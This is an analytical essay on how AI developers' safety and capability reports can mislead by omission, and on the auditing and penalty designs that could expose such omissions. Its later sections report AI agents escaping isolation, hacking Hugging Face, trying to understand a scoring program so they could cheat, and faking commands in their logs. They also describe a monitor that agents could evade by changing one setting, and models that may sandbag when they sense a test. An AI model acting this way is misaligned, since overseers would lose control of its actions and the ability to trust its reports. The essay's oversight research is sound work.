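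Google, by contrast, stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products in October, until at least the end of the year, because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (TechRadar, *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, 2026). Some of the disagreement may come from what counts as invalid. In November an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Under a bounty that counted only vulnerabilities, 89% of those reports would be invalid, yet Stenberg considered their quality high.

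Other programmes kept paying but asked for more proof. In *Raising the bar*, the code-hosting company GitHub required a working demonstration of the harm an attacker could do. Reports of problems on its published list of exclusions could now lower the sender's reputation score, and low-risk findings would earn branded merchandise instead of cash. For its Chrome and Android bounties, Google asked for short reports with a "reproducer", a file or set of steps that triggers the flaw.

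HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. AI had made flaws easy to find, but fixing them still took people's time.

A developer that pays for jailbreaks can require a prompt that reproduces the result, since its staff can run the prompt and see whether it works. There is no similarly quick way to check a claim that a model could help a novice make a virus, so bounties are better suited to safeguard weaknesses than to capability results. Bounties also pay outsiders to report flaws to a company, so they offer no direct evidence on whether a company would accept money to disclose its own flaws to the public.

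### Deposits that developers earn back

A small refundable fee would discourage mass submissions. If the sender in the bounty example had to pay $20 per report and got it back only for a valid one, 500 reports would cost almost $10,000 in lost fees. Kolt and colleagues suggest a similar deposit for developers who join a voluntary, confidential reporting scheme. Each developer would pay before joining and get the money back in stages if it took part in good faith. This commitment could also help with another problem they describe, that a developer may not want to expose itself unless its competitors do the same.

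Kolt and colleagues do not specify the amount, the timetable, who would hold the money or who would judge good faith. Suppose a developer deposits $100 million and gets $20 million back at the end of each of the next five years. If officials discover that it left out a material result, it loses whatever remains and pays a $1 million fine. Officials have a 20% chance of discovering the omission.

| When officials discover the omission | Deposit remaining | Cost if discovered | Average cost at a 20% chance |
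|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100m | $101m | $20.2m |
| Year 3 | $60m | $61m | $12.2m |
| Year 5 | $20m | $21m | $4.2m |
| After year 5 | $0 | $1m | $0.2m |

The deposit makes a discovered omission about a hundred times more expensive in the first year, but the effect fades as the deposit is returned. Officials could prevent this by requiring a new deposit for each major model.

If publishing the result would cost $50 million, the deposit would have to be $249 million to make hiding it equally expensive, leaving aside other losses from exposure. With a 50% chance of discovery, $99 million would be enough. At the 2% chance suggested earlier for an internal biology result, it would have to be about $2.5 billion. A deposit increases the loss from being caught but doesn't help officials catch anyone, so it would be of little use without inspections.

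The $100 million deposit would also cost honest developers $15 million over the five years if they could otherwise have earned 5% a year on the money. A 2% chance that officials wrongly find bad faith in the first year would add $2 million in expected cost. Smaller developers might be unable to raise the deposit unless its size depended on revenue.

The definition of good faith matters most, and it should name the conduct that forfeits the deposit, such as leaving out a result that the developer's own staff had marked as serious. If good faith meant only sending reports on time, a developer could recover its money with a series of trivial ones. The forfeited money should not go to the officials who decide whether a developer forfeits its deposit, because they would then profit from finding fault.

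### Mythos Preview as a warning and an advertisement

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 reported a dangerous capability and was also very good publicity. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix their software before similar models became common.

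The developer gave up revenue by not selling the model generally, which is one reason to take the announcement as a sincere warning. The technical evidence was also substantial. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

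Outsiders supported part of this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. UK AISI also found, in a simulated network attack, that the model could carry out a long intrusion.

Critics saw Glasswing as a marketing campaign. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to promote its GPT-2 model while withholding it as too dangerous. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, pointed out that the Firefox test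 was also easier than a real attack because the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains intruders, was off.

Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites an experiment in which eight existing models all found a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. However, the experimenters had isolated the relevant code for the models, which made the flaw much easier to find than it would be in a whole operating system.

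In May, curl's maintainers received a Mythos scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, concluded that the hype about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that this was only one project, and other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so there was less left to find.

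Later figures suggest that the capability was real but Anthropic overstated how severe the flaws were. In April it reported that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

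*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, though they may play down their own mistakes. Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that maintainers had fixed 202 of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while 245 had been withdrawn. That comparison is weak evidence about accuracy so far, because more than 2,000 other flaws were still awaiting a fix.

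Both readings can be true, since a company can be sincerely worried about a model and also see the value of saying so. The timing is a problem either way. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had used the model internally for at least six weeks before the announcement. The company received the attention in April, five months before the maintainers' lower ratings came out. Such publicity rewards a reported danger immediately, as did the $2 million payment that made exaggeration profitable.

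Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic published "hashes" of some of its unreleased reports, which would help with delayed confirmation. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to check that the company already had it in April.

A developer could do the same with the full record of a biology test, publishing its hash immediately and showing the record to approved experts later. The hash would prove that the developer had not rewritten the record, but not that the test was any good. The developer would also have to publish a hash for every test, or it could still choose which results to reveal.

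## What a report must contain for omissions to show

A developer that can choose which results to publish can mislead readers without falsifying any of them. It can report only its most reassuring run, make a half-hearted attempt to bring out the model's abilities, test a different version from the one it releases, or change the threshold after seeing the scores. Readers will notice what was left out only if the report has a designated place for it.

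### How an accurate report misleads

Suppose a biology test measures how much of a dangerous task a model can complete. A developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 15% or more. One of its models averages 20%, and its scores vary from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

A single run has a 16% chance of scoring below 15%, so the chance that ten independent runs all score 15% or higher is 0.84^10, or about 18%. A developer that runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score therefore has about an 82% chance of reporting a result below its own threshold.

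| Runs | Average of the lowest score | Chance that the lowest score is below 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 40% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 58% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 82% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 97% |

The developer could then truthfully write that the model scored 12% in a test with a 15% threshold. The average of all ten runs would fall below the threshold less than once in a thousand attempts, because averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation to 1.6 points. The highest of the ten scores would be almost 28% on average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing both the average and the maximum in most cases, since a single dangerous answer could be enough to cause serious harm.

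The format of a test can hide a danger. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first scores would have wrongly concluded that there had been no progress. This was not concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

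In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, reports that a Google spokesperson said the mode ran on the older model, so the existing safety evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Google had not confirmed this, but an exact version number in the first report would have shown which model Deep Think used.

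A company can also change how a threshold applies without changing the number. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule didn't apply to models designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it only makes sense as a rate of lying.) If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, so a score of 49% would not show that the model was within the limit.

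### Registration in medicine

Medicine has tried making researchers announce a study before they know its result. Antidepressant trials show why. Drug companies seeking approval had to submit their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, could compare the agency's files with what journals had printed. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were reported as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

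Leading medical journals made trial registration a condition of publication in 2005. A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and generally to post the results within a year of finishing the main measurements, whether or not the treatment worked. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under this law. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them and had met the deadline for 41%. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but had not yet fined anyone.

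Compliance was poor, but the researchers could use the register to count about 1,500 missing sets of results. Nobody can make such a count for AI tests, because they have no register.

Registering a trial doesn't stop researchers from changing what they measure. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against the outcomes its researchers had specified in advance. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them as new. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard under which authors should declare such changes, but they published only 23 of the 58 letters. Editors at one of the journals, *Annals of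 Internal Medicine*, disputed the method, partly because register entries can be incomplete or out of date.

Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to name their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

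Registration would generally be easier to game for AI tests than for drug trials. A drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients, so it is hard to run one in secret first to see how it turns out. An automated test of a model can take a few hours. A developer could run it privately ten times with different settings, choose the setting with the lowest score, and then register and publish a "first" run. Registration therefore works only if the developer also lists every run, including practice runs.

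A requirement to register test plans in advance should also allow changes. Testers often discover halfway through that a tool was broken or that a better prompt doubles the score, and holding them to the original plan would produce weaker tests. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer may reinterpret its results after registering, if it says so openly. If the plan itself would help an attacker, the developer can file it with a credible outside body instead of publishing it.

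### The fields of a useful report

| Field | What the developer enters | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Every test and run started, with dates, including abandoned ones and the reason for stopping | Missing bad results |
| Registration | The planned tests, number of runs, main measure and threshold, dated before testing | A switched measure or a moved threshold |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, staff hours, limits on time and tokens, and which safeguards were on | A weak attempt |
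| Model version | The exact version tested and how it differs from the one released | A safer or less capable stand-in |
| Uncertainty | Average, highest score, number of runs and margin of error | A lucky run |
| Redactions | The kind of detail removed, the reason, and who has seen the full text | A bad result removed as a trade secret |
| Completeness | A named executive's signature under the list of tests | Nothing by itself, but it makes a later omission a false statement |

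The list of tests is the most important entry, because without it a reader can't tell whether the other fields describe all ten runs or only the best one. Most lines could give just a test's name, date, version and score, or the reason for withholding the score.

A similar list of incidents would help. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public had heard about fewer than a quarter of them. But some of the published cases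 involved no loss of control, so the two numbers may not be comparable, and nobody can check without a list.

The elicitation entry needs numbers, because readers learn nothing from "we used state-of-the-art elicitation". If a developer reports a limit of one million tokens, for example, readers can see that the test may have understated the model's capability, since the newest models in UK AISI's network-attack test improved most beyond that point. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the time and token limits, the tools, the prompting method and, where possible, sample prompts. They also ask how hard testers tried to get past any safeguards that were on.

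Even a thorough and honest test is less reassuring if the model may have suspected it was being tested and held back, because the results would then reflect how it behaves when watched. The lowest tier of loss-of-control risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) already describes models that can recognise a test if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed to.

The version entry needs more detail for models that a developer uses only in-house, because there is no public release to compare them with. Charnock and colleagues would have developers state whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one and where its abilities are clearly greater. Developers would also state how long the model typically works without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Charnock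 and colleagues suggest giving commercially sensitive details, such as the model family, to regulators and auditors first and to the public after a short delay.

McCaslin and colleagues don't mark a developer down for withholding sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Readers then know that a competent outsider has seen what was withheld. The failed Illinois immunity bill didn't require developers to do this.

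The signed statement comes closest to the proof available to Milgrom's salesman, who could show that he had reported everything he knew. It can be brief: "Between 1 March and 20 April we started 14 scored tests of this model's biological capabilities, and all 14 are listed here." An executive who signs this after leaving out a fifteenth test has made a false statement, which is easier to prove than a misleading summary. The statement has to define a test, or the developer could call the fifteenth an informal experiment. Defining a test as any run that produced a score would close most of that gap. The signature deters omissions only if someone might check the list against the developer's computing logs, which is a job for auditors.

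### STREAM and three real system cards

STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") already covers much of this for chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is meant to measure, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's scores, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting its fuller version. For uncertainty, for example, the minimum is a margin of error, and the fuller version also requires the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient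 for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

The standard is meant to be hard to satisfy with empty sentences. It drops vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developer made a test, and asks instead whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Sample answers written for it show that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, so the work involved is a poor excuse for leaving them blank. Specific questions should also leave less room for the kind of boilerplate that filled companies' risk warnings.

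Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so they scored the reports on 23. Seven of these were not met even partly by any report. The other 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully by one or more.

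Individual tests did worse than those totals suggest. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and its long-form biology questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

The seven missing items included some of the most useful for detecting omissions. None of the companies fully described its elicitation, gave an example question, or stated which results would have changed its conclusion about the danger. Stating those results would let readers see whether a company had moved its threshold. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but neither explained how the results would combine into a higher risk rating.

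Google's report also shows how omitting a comparison can make a result seem less alarming. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made the scores look like ordinary progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The human scores for one test came from a harder version, so that comparison favours the model.

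The three companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the results are a poor guide to reports written in late 2026. They also probably overstate how much the average developer disclosed in 2025, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed available. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's 2026 account of its virology trial, which describes the participants, hours, tools and conflicting results, fits that impression, although STREAM doesn't yet cover trials with human participants.

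A high STREAM score would show only that a developer had described its tests well. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. Completing every field would not make different developers' scores comparable either. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argued that comparable transparency reports depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

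### When a hazard drops out of the data

However complete its fields are, a report won't include a hazard that falls below the reporting threshold. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, factories must publish how much of each listed chemical they release, but generally only if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. A factory that drops below these thresholds can stop reporting while still releasing the chemical, which can look like progress in the published data.

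Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 3,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,900. Its pollution has fallen by only 100 pounds, but it now uses too little solvent to have to report, so the public total falls by 3,000 pounds.

Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) found that the thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. The plants need not have been gaming the rules, because an honest reduction in use has the same effect on the data. But crediting public disclosure with the whole decline would overestimate how well it worked.

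AI developers can drop out of the data in similar ways. Signatories of the EU Code can skip some publications for a model that is about as safe as an existing one. OpenAI says in its framework that it need not update a European model report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which could happen often at the present pace of releases. When a developer stops running a test, as Anthropic may have done with its protocol trial, the series of results just ends.

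Once a developer has published a test for a dangerous capability, each later report should include a line giving the new score or the reason the test wasn't repeated. This would prevent most of the confusion. Environmental regulators could similarly have asked plants that fell below the threshold to keep reporting for another year or two.

### A developer's own promises as a checklist

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so outsiders can look in a developer's system cards for each promise in its framework.

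The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, did this with OpenAI's framework in September 2026. OpenAI had committed to assessing its models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It had defined three tiers of severity for most of them. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, and pointed especially to the lack of a risk assessment for loss of control.

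OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. It said this framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control.

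OpenAI promised to document the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with California's transparency report, and to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It didn't expressly promise to publish the tier. It also said that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The complaint about missing tiers is therefore weaker than the complaint about the missing assessment. California law requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments at release, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published some account of the result.

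An earlier dispute was also about wording. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which the model had not shown. This condition is of little use on a checklist because, as Gallagher notes, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

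Vague wording is common in these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An outsider cannot show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without publishing a record of the changes.

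The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues used a demanding standard, borrowed from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing version of each commitment would have scored 54%, so companies chose to leave much of the vagueness in. The study measured what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. It came out in December 2025, just before California's law required large developers to publish and explain material changes.

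Holding developers to their frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, saying it sets risk tiers but ties no binding safeguards to them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the voluntary policy, said its strict thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

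A legislature can limit this retreat by setting the minimum fields in law and letting developers choose only what to add. It could also require every promise in a framework to name an action, the event that triggers it, a deadline and the document that will report the result. OpenAI's promise would then have read something like "we will publish a loss-of-control tier in the system card on the day of release", and readers could easily have checked it against the system card.

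## Outside checks by auditors, regulators and insiders

An executive who signs an incomplete list of tests takes a risk only if somebody might find the missing test. Auditors can look for it in the developer's records, regulators can demand those records, and employees may already know about it. But American state fines are so low that a developer could save money by leaving out its worst result, even if it were certain to be caught.

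### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a developer gains g by leaving out an alarming result. Auditors check a fraction a of all reports, an audit finds the omission with probability d, and the developer then loses s. A developer that cares only about the average cost does best to be honest if:

a × d × s ≥ g

If publishing a result would cost a developer $50 million, the developer saves that much by leaving it out. Auditors who check a fifth of all reports and find half of the omissions in them catch one omission in ten, so the sanction has to be at least $500 million to deter the omission. The table shows how large a gain each law's maximum fine would deter at the same one-in-ten chance of being caught.

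| Law | Largest fine for one omission | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1m | $0.1m |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3m | $0.3m |
| EU AI Act, for a developer with $10bn in turnover | $300m | $30m |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, for an omission lasting a year | $365m | $36.5m |

The maximum European fine reaches $500 million for a developer with turnover of about $16.7 billion, but the Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the violation. The figure for the FRONTIER Act assumes that a court would treat an incomplete report as a new violation every day until the developer corrected it. Anything else the developer loses when auditors catch it, such as customers, also counts towards the $500 million.

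Instead of raising the fine, a legislature can raise the audit rate and the share of omissions that audits find (d). If auditors checked every report, the necessary sanction would fall to $100 million, and if they also found 90% of omissions, it would fall to $56 million. But Brundage and colleagues wrote that a limited audit can't detect capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation. For those capabilities, d is zero however often such audits happen, so no fine is large enough to deter omissions.

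Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 5% of the honest developers they check, the necessary sanction rises to $556 million, and an honest developer would lose $5.6 million on average. Developers therefore need a fair way to contest large fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must hear a developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

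The number of auditors limits how many reports they can check. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Rerunning tests and reading the records

An auditor who reruns a test learns what the model can do, but not what the developer knew. In an earlier example, a model averaged 20% on a biology test with a 15% threshold, and its developer reported only the lowest of ten scores, say 12%. If an auditor ran the test ten more times, their average would fall within about three points of 20% in 95% of cases, which would show that the model needed extra safeguards. But if an honest developer ran the test only once, the model would score 12% or less about one time in 18, so the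 auditor couldn't tell whether the developer had hidden higher scores or got a low one by chance.

Auditors can also expose weak elicitation by rerunning a test, provided they get enough computing power and a version of the model without safeguards, but they can rerun only the tests they know about.

The developer's unredacted records can show what it knew. An auditor with these records and the computing logs can compare every scored run with the signed list of tests and check that each redaction covers what the developer says it covers. This costs much less than a new biology trial. But staff may not have recorded everything, and an auditor who works from a folder the developer prepared sees only what the developer chose to include.

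### How much access an auditor needs

Developers are reluctant to let auditors examine a model's internal workings because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 25 November 2026) measured whether more test questions or more computing power could make up for limited access.

The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could access. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

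| Task for the probe | What it audited | Questions | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More questions and a larger probe |
| Tell whether a developer reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
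| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to a first hidden layer |

Asking more questions and using larger probes improved lie detection only modestly. On kinds of lie that were not in the probes' training data, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

A developer that wants to keep its model's internals private could therefore let a fairness auditor ask more questions instead. This would work badly for an auditor who suspects the developer of substituting answers, which is the closest of the three problems to a misleading safety report.

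The classifiers are weak stand-ins for frontier models. They only sort inputs into categories, and those in the fairness task took just five input values from synthetic data. A frontier model writes open-ended text and has many more layers, so the most useful layer and the number of questions that a given level of access replaces are both unlikely to be exactly the same. The lie-detection results are a better guide because they come from language models.

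The researchers also trained the probes on examples already labelled as honest or manipulated, which a real auditor rarely has. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a minimum. None of the three tasks required finding a test that a developer had left out. Logs and documents would probably help more with that than hidden layers, and the researchers suggest adding them to future studies.

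### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Regulators already do this in other industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and bank supervisors work permanently inside the largest American banks.

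METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the first trial in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. The monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing one setting let an agent avoid it completely. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The trial suggests that inside access can substantially raise the chance of finding a problem, although it covered only one system at one company.

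Charnock and colleagues set out four options for telling the public about an assessment:

| What evaluators publish | What readers learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement | The developer, purpose and dates | Readers may assume that the findings were good |
| A summary report | Main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't judge the evidence |
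| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and open questions as well | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency.

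The paper also considers an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but not the announcement of the assessment's purpose and dates. In Dye's model, a developer can hide a bad result because readers don't know that it exists. Under this clause they would know, so careful readers would treat blocked findings as bad news. Less careful readers might be reassured by the fact that an assessment took place, which could benefit the developer.

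Sharing documents with evaluators also carries a legal risk for the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes and incident reports may become open to compelled disclosure once shared. A law that encourages embedded assessments would therefore have to specify whether plaintiffs can obtain what the evaluators saw.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's promise includes ongoing access. These promises are voluntary. If developers choose when to invite evaluators, they may do so mainly when they expect good results.

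### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation later that month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice to work with more data.

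METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

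OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Readers depend on OpenAI's own 37-page account for what happened outside those dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that account came out on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand.

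Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to understand the program that scored their test so they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small experiments, but they show that an auditor can't assume a model's activity log is accurate.

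The investigators could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, though they could request more data, and OpenAI provided several additional sets.

At first the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with search terms. On the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 from a simpler search meant to find every agent that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

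An auditor could check a list of capability tests in the same way, by picking 100 scored runs at random from the computing logs and looking for each one in the list. If the developer had left out 5% of its runs, the sample would include at least one omitted run more than 99% of the time. If it had left out one run in 1,000, the chance would be only about 10%. A developer might hide a single alarming result, so the auditor would also have to search the logs for particular kinds of test.

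OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is helpful, but readers can't verify it.

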